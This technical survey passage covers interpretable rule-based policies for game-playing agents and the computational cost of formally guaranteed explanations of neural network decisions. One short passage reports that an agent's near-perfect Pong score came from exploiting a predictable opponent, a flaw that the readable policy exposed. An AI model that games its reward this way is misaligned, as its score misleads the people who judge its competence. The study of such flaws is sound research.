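Deleting passages and rerunning a language model reconstructs a reason after the fact. This would be unnecessary if people could read the agent's policy, which is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for every possible action, in each situation. In agents that learn by trial and error, the policy is usually a neural network. If it is a short list of rules instead, the rules that produced a decision also explain it, at least from the symbols onwards. Researchers have mostly used video games to test how much performance an agent loses with such a policy, because a game's score is a ready measure of it.

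### Learning rules for a small platform game

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a system that learns weighted rules. In GetOut, one of the paper's test games, the agent must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy. It can go left, go right, jump or stand still.

NUDGE takes as input a list of the objects on the screen with their types and positions, which can come from an object detector or the game itself. Functions for each relation then turn this list into facts with probabilities, for example that the enemy is close to the agent with probability 0.9.

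Next, NUDGE generates candidate rules. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained neural agent to guide the search. It starts with a bare rule, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. It then compares each new rule with the neural agent in many recorded situations. If the neural agent jumps with probability 0.8 and goes right with probability 0.2, while the rule gives 0.9 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. NUDGE adds up these values and divides by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that a vague rule doesn't score highly just because it nearly always applies. The highest-scoring rules are extended again in the next round.

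Finally, the agent plays the game with these rules, and training adjusts their weights. A second network estimates how much reward to expect, and training raises the weights of rules that led to better results than expected. When Delfosse and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in a game called Loot, the score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as for random play.

One of the rules that NUDGE learned for GetOut, with a weight of 0.574, is

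`jump(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).`

In words, the agent should jump if an enemy is close. Another rule, with a weight of 0.291, is that it should go right if it doesn't have the key and the key is to its right.

Suppose the agent has no key, the key is to its right, and the enemy is close with probability 0.9. Leaving out the other rules, jumping scores 0.574 × 0.9 = 0.52 and going right scores 0.291 × 1 = 0.29, so the agent will most likely jump. If the enemy is further away and the probability drops to 0.2, jumping scores 0.11 and the agent will most likely go right. It can then explain that it went right because it doesn't have the key and the key is on its right.

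Some of the readable text plays no part in the decision. In 3Fishes, the agent eats smaller fish and dodges bigger ones. The conditions in its learned rules accurately show what triggered a move, but the researchers added the rule names, which describe each rule's purpose. Two of the published rules, "down to dodge" and "up to eat", have the same conditions, which are that the other fish is bigger than the agent and to its left. An agent that explained a move with the name "up to eat" would therefore claim to be trying to eat a fish bigger than itself.

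### Who supplies the objects and the vocabulary

For Atari games, NUDGE gets its objects from a software library that reads them from the game's memory, which avoids the hard problem of recognising them in the picture. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built INSIGHT, which learns to find objects itself. Two pretrained vision models label about 10,000 frames of each game, and a smaller network learns to predict the objects' positions from these labels.

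Training on the game's reward then refines this network. In the racing game Enduro, this training cut the average position error for the objects the policy used from 12.2 to 6.7 per cent of the screen's width or height. Across all objects, the error rose slightly in four of five games. Training apparently helped the network locate the objects that mattered for the score while making it slightly less accurate on the rest.

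*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that split their work into stages people can inspect one by one. The first stage extracts objects and their properties, the second computes relations between them, and the third chooses an action. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents a later version that learns to extract objects without labelled examples.

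People usually supply the vocabulary. For GetOut, Delfosse and colleagues gave NUDGE six terms, which cover an object's type, whether two objects are close, whether one is to the left or right of another, and whether the agent has the key. They acknowledge that NUDGE can match a neural policy only if its vocabulary is expressive enough. In the game Seaquest, for example, a submarine rescues divers and must surface when it runs low on oxygen. Without a term for low oxygen, NUDGE could not learn a rule for surfacing at the right time, however long it trained.

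Even a familiar term can need a different definition in each game. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) note that "left of the ladder" in the platform game Kangaroo should also require being on the same platform, while "left of the diver" in Seaquest can ignore height. Earlier systems relied on experts to program each definition. GRAIL has a language model write a general definition, then adapts it to the game by training on reward. Reward alone could leave "left" and "right" swapped, like the two bits in the XOR task, so training also penalises departures from the language model's version.

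According to Shindo and colleagues, GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-made definitions in simplified games without enemies. In the full games, they found a trade-off between earning reward and completing the game's goals. The learned definitions also make the rules harder to read correctly, since words can lose their ordinary meanings. In Skiing, "left" came to cover a diagonal area above each flag, because the skier has to start steering early.

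### Scores beside neural agents

Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE did better than DQN, a standard neural agent, on the Atari game Asterix and about as well on Freeway. An expert had supplied the candidate rules for both games. Luo and colleagues later ran NUDGE on more games and compared it with INSIGHT and two neural agents. INSIGHT's policy is a set of short equations that calculate a score for each action from the objects' positions. The first neural agent has the same network architecture as INSIGHT but chooses actions directly from the network's internal representation of the image. The second receives only the objects' predicted positions.

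| Game | INSIGHT | Neural, from images | Neural, from positions | NUDGE | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | −7.2 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | – | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 2.4 | 310 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | – | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 80 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 0 | 20,182 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 3.4 | 32 |
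| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 29.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | – | 15,693 |

INSIGHT had a higher average score than the neural agent that worked from images in seven of the nine games. With only three training runs per game, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. In Enduro, for example, the neural agent's standard deviation was larger than its average score. It is safer to conclude that using equations lowered scores little or not at all in these games.

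NUDGE's low scores probably reflect poorly fitting rule templates as well as any general weakness of readable rules. Its software had no ready-made templates for most of these games, so Luo and colleagues adapted the one for Asterix. The three gaps in NUDGE's column are games for which nobody had supplied the true positions of the objects.

The second neural agent did worse than the first in six games, although its policy was just as unreadable, so restricting an agent to object positions can lower performance by itself. INSIGHT's equations face the same restriction but beat the second agent in eight games, probably because they learn by imitating a neural policy that plays the game during training with access to richer information. Object positions therefore seem to be good enough for choosing actions in most of these games, but a poor basis for discovering a good strategy.

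The equations are faithful, but not necessarily easy to read. When Luo and colleagues gave them to GPT-4 and simply asked for an explanation, it said little more than that the policy was complex. They had to guide it through the variables step by step. Even then, one published explanation of a move in Pong gets the motion of the agent's own paddle wrong. A player who depends on GPT-4 to understand the equations is relying on a language model's text, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

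### Rules that choose between skills

NUDGE's rules choose individual moves, and their number grows quickly in a complicated game. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, which uses rules only to choose between broader skills. A separate neural network carries out each skill. The rules for Seaquest fit in four lines, and the agent uses the first rule that applies.

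1. Surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers.
2. Fight if an enemy is close.
3. Rescue a diver if one is available.
4. Otherwise, fight.

These rules contain four conditions. Emunds and colleagues count 16 rules with 46 conditions for NUDGE in the same game. To follow one decision, a reader has to check an average of 3 conditions for NEXUS and about 24 for NUDGE. But these counts leave out the neural skills. The rules fully explain why the submarine is rescuing a diver, but they don't explain at all why it went under the shark on its way.

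Over six training runs, NEXUS matched or outperformed standard neural agents in most comparisons. In Seaquest, it earned more points and rescued more divers. The neural agents mostly shot at enemies, which earns points but isn't the game's stated goal.

Part of this advantage doesn't come from readability. A language model used the game manual to write a separate reward for each skill, and people then checked and corrected these rewards. One version of NEXUS had the same rewards but used a neural network to choose between the skills, and it also scored well. The readable rules made more difference when Emunds and colleagues removed all the enemies from Seaquest after training. The standard neural agents did badly, even though this change should make the game easier, and the version with a neural chooser coped only partly. The versions with rules improved. Without enemies, the rule for fighting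 a nearby enemy never applies, so the agent can rescue divers instead.

A third version lets several conditions hold at once and has a network choose among the skills they permit. In one published example, an enemy and a diver are both within reach, and the submarine fights. Emunds and colleagues, who built the agent, had to guess why, writing that this is "likely" because the diver is near the enemy. They recommend the third version for games with many ambiguous situations and the version with fixed rules where interpretability matters most.

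*BlendRL* (2024), the system that GRAIL extends, mixes rules and a neural network at the level of individual moves. For each action, the final probability is

*β* × (neural probability) + (1 − *β*) × (rule probability),

where *β* is the neural part's share of control. Suppose a coconut is flying towards the kangaroo and *β* is 0.8. The neural part gives "jump" a probability of 0.7, and the rules, which favour walking to the ladder, give it 0.1. The result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and nearly all of it comes from the neural part.

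Readable rules can also set the share *β*. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the neural part when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logical part when nothing is around. The agent can therefore explain faithfully why the network was mostly in control, but it can explain its moves least when it is in danger.

### Copying a neural policy

An easier approach is to train an ordinary neural agent and then fit a readable policy to its behaviour. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. In about 29 per cent, researchers extracted rules, decision trees or similar models from a trained network. The end-to-end version of SCoBots uses this approach for its final stage, whereas INSIGHT fits its equations while the neural policy is still learning.

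The copy's value as an explanation depends on which policy chooses the agent's actions. If the copy takes over, as in INSIGHT, its equations are the agent's real policy, so any difference from the original may lower its score but doesn't make the explanation unfaithful. If the neural network stays in control and the copy only explains it, the explanation may be wrong wherever the two differ.

The usual measure for this second arrangement is the rate of agreement, the share of situations in which both policies choose the same action. A copy that agrees 97 per cent of the time still differs on 30 moves in a game of 1,000. If an enemy was close on those 30 moves, the copy fails in the situations people are most likely to ask about. The rate also depends on where the test situations come from. A copy may match the network well in situations the network usually reaches, then make one different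 move and reach a situation in which it has never had to imitate the network. Two policies can also choose the same action for different reasons, so even full agreement on a test set would not prove that the network used the same conditions as the copy.

Scores cannot replace this measure, because two agents can earn the same score in Pong with quite different moves. The neural agents in Luo and colleagues' table were also trained separately from the policy that INSIGHT's equations imitated, and the table doesn't show how often the equations agreed with that policy. Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy. They also warn of drift, in which the copy gradually stops matching the network. A developer who retrains the network has to make and test a new copy, much as the builders of VERA would have to update its self-model.

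### Explaining one decision in the user's own terms

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) leave the agent's policy unchanged and explain individual decisions. Users name the concepts they care about, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and provide examples to train a classifier to recognise each one. If a user then proposes a different plan, the system explains why the agent's plan is better.

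The main example is a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system simulates walking left in the agent's internal model of the game, and the move fails. To find out why, the system lists the concepts that were absent when the move failed. Say these are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". It then samples similar situations. Whenever walking left succeeds, it crosses off any listed concept that is absent there too, since the move doesn't require it. If the agent can walk left without the key and away from a ladder, only "no skull on the left" remains, and the system gives this as the reason.

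If the alternative would work but cost more, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. For example, when the user suggests attacking the skull, the explanation is that attacking while a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

The method can also detect when the user's vocabulary lacks the concept needed for an explanation. If the true obstacle is a locked gate and the user has no concept for gates, sampling should eventually eliminate every candidate, and the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. With too few samples, an irrelevant concept may survive by coincidence, so the system calculates its confidence in each explanation and withholds those below a threshold.

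The agent loses no performance, since its policy doesn't change, but the explanation is less faithful to the agent's reasoning. It describes what would happen in the game according to the agent's internal model, not how the agent arrived at its plan, and the method assumes that the agent chooses soundly given that model. An agent that jumps over skulls out of habit, without ever considering a walk to the left, would receive the same explanation as one that compared both options. The explanation is also local, because it relies on situations close to the two plans and may not hold elsewhere in the game.

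### The dispute over accuracy and readability

Stan and colleagues write that gains in accuracy from the 1990s onwards often came with a loss of interpretability, but that some researchers consider this trade-off a myth. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

The game results support both views. Outside Pong, most of the older readable systems in Luo and colleagues' comparison did far worse than the neural agents, but INSIGHT closed that gap with equations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case. Neural Logic Machines could solve simple tasks, but people could not read the rules they learned. A later design, the Differentiable Logic Machine, replaced the small networks in those machines with graded versions of "and" and "or". It produced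 readable rules, performed about as well or better, and needed less time and memory.

Rules can also improve performance, especially when a task changes after training. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of their games without retraining them.

| Altered game | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot with new chest colours | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
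| 3Fishes with colour instead of size | −0.6 | −0.4 | 3.3 |

In the first two games, both agents played as they had learned to. For 3Fishes, the researchers edited NUDGE's rules, replacing "is bigger than" with "has the same colour". They did not edit the neural agent's policy, so the comparison is uneven, but the ability to make such an edit is an advantage of readable rules. The researchers also designed these games to require reasoning about relations, which suits NUDGE. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that is closer to a practical task, INSIGHT completed 63 per cent of its drives, compared with 49 per cent for its neural counterpart.

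These results support Rudin's side for tasks where a few recognisable objects determine the right move and somebody has supplied suitable terms for them. They are weaker evidence about tasks without such a list of objects. The neural agents used for comparison were also modest performers. In Seaquest, INSIGHT and the neural agents all scored below a seventh of the human score, whereas Emunds and colleagues cite Agent57, a neural system that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. A readable policy that matches a modest neural agent may therefore still perform much worse than the best one. Where readable policies did well, people or pretrained models had often done extra work on object labels, rules or rewards, so some of the burden of making policies readable fell on design rather than performance.

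A readable policy can also reveal flaws that an agent's score does not show. INSIGHT scored 20.9 out of a possible 21 on Pong, but GPT-4's explanation of its policy showed that the agent's moves depended more on the position of the opponent's paddle than on the ball. Luo and colleagues suspect that the agent was exploiting an opponent that always plays the same way. Shindo and colleagues report that neural agents often learn this strategy too, and that such agents generalise poorly even when the game changes only slightly.

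## The computing cost of guaranteed explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues generated explanations for Montezuma's Revenge from samples of similar situations, so an irrelevant concept could remain in an explanation by coincidence. A guaranteed explanation must hold in every possible situation, including unsampled ones. The standard guaranteed explanation is called a sufficient reason.

### What a sufficient reason guarantees

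On the grid, the labels of five cells were a sufficient reason, because with those fixed no route could be shorter than six moves. Formally, let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input with *n* features, and *S* a set of some of those features. Write (*x*ₛ; *z*) for an input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and all the others from some other input *z*. The set *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision *f*(*x*) if

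*f*(*x*ₛ; *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*.

All *n* features together always meet this condition, but listing them explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A reason is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. A minimal reason can still have more features than the smallest reason.

Paul and colleagues give an example in which a system reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the top one is greater than the bottom one. For 000 on top and 101 below, the answer is "no". The smallest reason for this answer is the first digit of each number, because a top number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and a bottom number that starts with 1 is at least 4.

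Another minimal reason consists of the middle digit of the top number and the first and last digits of the bottom number. With those three fixed, the top number is at most 5 and the bottom number is at least 5, so the top number cannot be greater. This reason is equally correct but longer and harder to follow. The example has five minimal reasons, and four of them need three digits.

For pictures, researchers often use a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs *z* in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount *ε*. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, *ε* = 1 allows any picture, while *ε* = 0.2 lets a black pixel become dark grey but not white. With a small *ε*, the guarantee covers faint smudges and small changes in lighting, but not a different digit written over the first.

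Both versions concern only the class the network picks. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that two inputs covered by the same reason can receive the same class with very different confidence. Systems such as Scallop pass probabilities to their rules, so if the fixed pixels guarantee the label "ghost" but allow its probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.51, the program's final answer might still change.

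### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal reason is the deletion algorithm, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every feature.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any allowed value.
3. Ask a verifier whether the decision could now change. A verifier is a program that either finds an input for which the decision changes or proves that there is none.
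4. If the decision could change, put the feature back in the set. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn.

The table shows the algorithm at work on the binary numbers, starting with the first digit of the top number.

| Digit freed | Largest top number | Smallest bottom number | Could the answer change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, first | 4 | 5 | No | Stays free |
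| Top, middle | 6 | 5 | Yes | Goes back |
| Top, last | 5 | 5 | No | Stays free |
| Bottom, first | 5 | 1 | Yes | Goes back |
| Bottom, middle | 5 | 5 | No | Stays free |
| Bottom, last | 5 | 4 | Yes | Goes back |

The algorithm ends with the three-digit reason. It would have found the two-digit one if it had left the two first digits until last. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, note that the problem is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. For pictures, Paul and colleagues use a rule of thumb, freeing dark pixels and those near the edges first. Without such a rule, an algorithm that works from top to bottom tends to leave the explanation in the bottom half of the picture.

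For six digits, anyone can do the verifier's job by hand. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so the algorithm calls the verifier 784 times. If 700 pixels are free to vary and each can take 256 shades, a single call covers a number of possible pictures that is 1,686 digits long.

A verifier therefore works with ranges instead of single pictures. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns the inputs 0, 1 and 1 to class 2. They fix the last two inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron adds the third input to twice the first and twice the second, so its output lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 scores higher whatever the first input is, so the last two inputs are a sufficient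 reason for the classification.

In larger networks, the ranges often overlap even when the decision cannot change, because the calculation ignores how the neurons depend on each other. An exact verifier then has to split the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so each neuron has two cases. Twenty such neurons allow about a million combinations, and 128 allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Good verifiers rule out most combinations early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

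The calls also tend to get slower as the algorithm proceeds. According to *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), each freed feature enlarges the space the verifier has to search.

### Fewer calls and cheaper ones

Testing all the features at once on separate computers would save time but can produce a wrong explanation. For example, under the driving rule from the experiments on reasoning shortcuts, a car might stop in front of both a red light and a pedestrian. Freeing either one alone doesn't change the decision, but freeing both does, so separate tests would wrongly discard both. The deletion algorithm keeps the pedestrian because the light is still free when it tests the pedestrian.

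Testing features separately can safely show which ones an explanation must keep. If letting one feature vary while the others stay fixed can change the decision, every sufficient reason must contain that feature. A developer can run all of these tests in parallel.

Binary search can reduce the number of calls by freeing half of the remaining features at once and narrowing the search only if the decision could change. For 784 pixels, a plain version takes about ten calls for each pixel it keeps, so it saves work only if the reason has fewer than about 80 pixels. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) builds on the observation that all the calls for one explanation use the same network and input and differ only in which features they fix, so a verifier may be able to reuse work from earlier calls.

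Reducing the computation in each call usually makes the explanation longer. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. They then free as many pixels as they can while the sum of those limits stays below the lead, without testing the pixels one by one. If the lead is 1.0 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the method can free the first two together but not all three. Graphics processors can do these calculations quickly, and the method produced guaranteed explanations for a type of image network on which exact verifiers are impractical. But because the limits are overestimates, the explanation can include pixels that the decision doesn't depend on, so it is sufficient but not always minimal.

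Bassan, Elboher and colleagues shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the output ranges enough to cover the resulting error. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is then provably sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the small network may still be sufficient for the original, so the method tests it again on a slightly larger network. The explanation shrinks as the network grows. They report that this produces shorter explanations in less time than earlier verifier-based methods.

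Explanations take more computation when an agent acts repeatedly. Explaining *k* moves together means giving the verifier *k* copies of the network, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network being verified. Its preferred method goes through the moves one at a time, so each call to the verifier involves only one copy.

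### What researchers have proved about the cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast computing time grows with input size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied it to three types of model with yes-or-no features. The table gives their results, with a row added for minimal reasons.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
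|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is a minimal reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Up to *n* questions of the kind above |
| Is there a reason with at most *k* features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which researchers treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, such as checking whether a set of pixels is sufficient, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but no known method can always confirm quickly that there are no counterexamples.

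Finding the smallest reason for a network's output combines both difficulties, because it requires searching through sets of features for one that has no counterexample. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so researchers believe it would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in a single step.

The smallest reason for a linear model's decision is easy to compute because each feature pushes for or against the decision by a fixed amount. An algorithm can sort the features by the strength of their push and take them from the top until they guarantee the decision.

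The result for decision trees is more relevant to readable policies. A tree reaches a decision by checking a series of conditions. Together, these conditions are always a sufficient reason for the decision, so the agent gets an explanation without extra computation. The agent can also quickly drop unnecessary conditions one at a time. But finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete, even though trees are a standard example of a model people can read.

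Settling for a reason that is nearly the smallest doesn't help much in theory. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for neural networks, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of roughly √*n* of the smallest is as hard as finding the smallest, where *n* is the number of input features. The result concerns growth as *n* increases, not any particular size, but for 784 pixels √*n* is 28, so this guarantee would allow a reason of 560 pixels where 20 were enough.

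Researchers have also relaxed the guarantee, so that the decision only has to stay the same with at least a set probability, such as 70 per cent, when the other features vary at random. This makes explanations shorter, but the deletion algorithm may then keep features that aren't needed. Suppose a robot enters a room unless the room is dark and its lamp is off, and the room is now dark with the lamp on. If both features vary freely and each value is equally likely, the robot enters in 75 per cent of cases, so even an empty explanation meets the 70 per cent threshold. Fixing only "dark" lowers the figure to 50 per cent. If the algorithm tries removing the lamp first, it therefore keeps the lamp in the explanation, although an empty explanation would do.

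Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, trace the difference between local and global explanations to whether fixing another feature can lower the probability that the decision stays the same. For a single decision it can, and finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. When the probability is averaged over all inputs, fixing another feature never lowers it. If the average is taken over a fixed set of recorded examples, finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time, even for a neural network. An agent could therefore work out with fairly little computation which features generally settle its decisions, but this would not show which ones settled a particular decision.

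These proofs cover the hardest cases as inputs grow without limit, so they don't predict how long it would take to explain a decision by one small network. Researchers typically construct such cases by building a difficult logical puzzle into a network's weights, and nobody has shown that networks trained on pictures of digits resemble them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis centres on the worst case, and call for work on what makes a type of model hard to explain in practice. They take a step in that direction by proving, under a standard kind of assumption, that finding the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter a decision is easier for certain networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

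### Explaining the symbols before the pixels

Paul and colleagues reduce the cost with their two-step method, which works backwards from the decision to the symbols and then to the pixels.

For the binary numbers, the symbolic step starts from the rule that the answer is "yes" if 4*a* + 2*b* + *c* > 4*x* + 2*y* + *z*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the top digits and *x*, *y* and *z* the bottom ones. The answer was "no", so the six labels contradict this inequality. A solver looks for the smallest set of labels that contradicts it, and finds *a* = 0 and *x* = 1. This symbolic problem is small enough for the solver to find the smallest reason, which the deletion algorithm might have missed.

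The second step runs the deletion algorithm on the pictures of those two digits. It needs at most 1,568 calls to the verifier, compared with 4,704 for all six pictures. Each call also checks a network with only 20 hidden neurons, because the network reads one digit at a time and the rule makes the comparison. The purely neural systems that Paul and colleagues trained for the same tasks had thousands of neurons, too many for the verifier to handle in a reasonable time.

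The study compared four ways of producing an explanation on a laptop. One was SHAP, a widely used heuristic that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output but gives no guarantee. The table shows the average time for each.

| Task | Guarantee for any picture | Guarantee for small changes | Heuristic after symbolic step | Heuristic on whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers, 6 digits | 2 min 4 s | 1 min 54 s | 1 s | 8 min 55 s |
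| Compare two numbers, 8 digits | 2 min 25 s | 2 min 10 s | 1 s | 21 min 25 s |
| Match a pattern, 8 digits | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 26 s | 1 s | 16 min 37 s |
| Shortest path on the grid | 8 min 13 s | 10 min 4 s | 1 s | 20 h 45 min 32 s |

The symbolic step affected running time more than the guarantee did. A guaranteed explanation of the grid took about eight minutes with the symbolic step, while a heuristic explanation without it took nearly 21 hours. The heuristic's explanations of the whole system were short but poor, because they included pixels from every picture, even pictures that had no bearing on the answer.

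The symbolic step also accounted for most of the reduction in length. On the grid, the cells that mattered held roughly 1,780 of the 10,000 pixels on average. The guaranteed explanations contained 1,617, so the verifier could leave out only about one in eleven of the pixels in those cells. Such an explanation helps identify the three ghosts that blocked the route, but it gives little information about why the network recognised them as ghosts.

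The weaker guarantee took longer than the full one for the grid and for the eight-digit pattern. This may be because more pixels can be freed when each can change only slightly. Proving that no counterexample exists often takes longer than finding one, and every freed pixel makes later calls to the verifier harder. Developers who choose the weaker guarantee to save time should therefore measure whether it is faster.

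If the agent has only one second, the obvious choice is to use a heuristic after the symbolic step. The agent can then still guarantee which symbols determined the decision, but not which pixels determined the symbols. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues used a verifier to check heuristic explanations of other networks and found that most were not sufficient.

The two-step method assumes that the network labels each picture independently of the others. If the network took the whole grid as input, it could use a pixel in one cell to label another cell, and explaining the cells separately would no longer be enough. Paul and colleagues leave this case to later work. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a design choice in particular systems, not a requirement of neurosymbolic AI, so the method doesn't cover the whole field.

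### The cost of the symbolic part

The symbolic step was fast in these tests because the rules received one definite label for each picture. When a system passes probabilities to its rules, even finding the answer can take a lot of computation. In the two-bit XOR task, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the first picture shows a 1, and 0.2 that the second does. The answer is 1 if exactly one picture shows a 1, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

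The calculation, called weighted model counting, adds up the probabilities of all combinations of symbols that satisfy the rules. Two bits have four combinations, but 25 cells with four possible labels each have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Marra and colleagues note that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers generally believe that such counting is even harder than finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network.

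Instead of going through the combinations one by one, many systems compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. For XOR, the circuit computes *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* and *q* are the two probabilities. The system compiles the circuit once, and each evaluation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. This suits explanations that test one symbol after another, because every test evaluates the same rules with slightly different numbers. But the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rules, and the system may then run out of memory before it produces any answer. Better use of graphics processors speeds up evaluation but does not shrink the circuit.

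Approximation reduces the computation further, and the methods that Marra and colleagues review differ in how much of the guarantee they preserve. An "anytime" method computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability and narrows them as time allows. For example, an agent that takes any route more likely to be safe than not can stop computing once the bounds are 0.62 and 0.80, because both are above 0.5. An explanation based on such bounds can still carry a guarantee. Sampling some of the combinations often takes less computation, but it gives only an estimate and may miss a rare combination that would change the decision.

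A third approach, A-NeSI, trains neural networks to predict the result of the probabilistic calculation. The system can then answer repeated questions quickly, but its answers are approximations. A trace of the rules would describe what the system should have computed, and its fidelity would depend on how well the network approximates the rules for that input.

Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. They cite work on protein design in which a simplified training calculation handled several thousand interacting amino acids at once. The method approximates only during training and uses a conventional solver to make predictions, so the approximation need not make explanations of the final decisions less reliable.

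### Networks that output their own reasons

The methods described so far all analyse a network after training. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train a network to output a sufficient reason along with its answer. A second output gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the pixels that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The reason is a self-explanation in the strict sense because the agent's own network produces it.

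During training, each picture goes through the network twice. The first pass produces an answer and a reason. For the second pass, the training program keeps the pixels in the reason, alters the others, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Training then minimises the sum

prediction error + *λ* × (error in the second pass) + *ξ* × (size of the reason).

The last term is necessary because a reason containing the whole picture would always pass the second test. Raising *ξ* gives shorter reasons that fail more often. The program can set the other pixels to black, give them random values, or use an attack, which searches for small changes likely to alter the answer. The table shows results for training with attacks on three collections of pictures, MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and ImageNet (also everyday objects).

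| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 min | 8 min | 21 h |
| Training with reasons | 30 min | 53 min | 80 h |
| Time per reason, this method | about 0.000001 s | about 0.00001 s | about 0.0001 s |
| Time per reason, three heuristics | 0.1–4 s | 0.8–195 s | 119–267 s |
| Reasons that withstood an attack | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Change in accuracy | +0.15% | −1.96% | −4.7% |

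Training took about four to seven times as long as ordinary training, mainly because of the attacks. After that, producing an explanation takes almost no time. On ImageNet, the time saved makes up for the extra 59 hours of training after roughly 800 to 1,800 explanations, depending on which heuristic is used for comparison. On MNIST, it takes about 13,500 explanations when compared with the fastest heuristic. Training without attacks can be much faster. When the pixels outside the explanation were set to black, training on MNIST took 27 seconds, less than ordinary training, because a higher learning rate worked best.

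Accuracy also fell, and it fell further on harder tasks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur could reduce this drop by giving less weight to the two extra terms, but the reasons might then be worse. In two language tasks, judging film reviews and comparing sentences, accuracy fell by less than one per cent, but the reasons contained between 29 and 54 per cent of the text.

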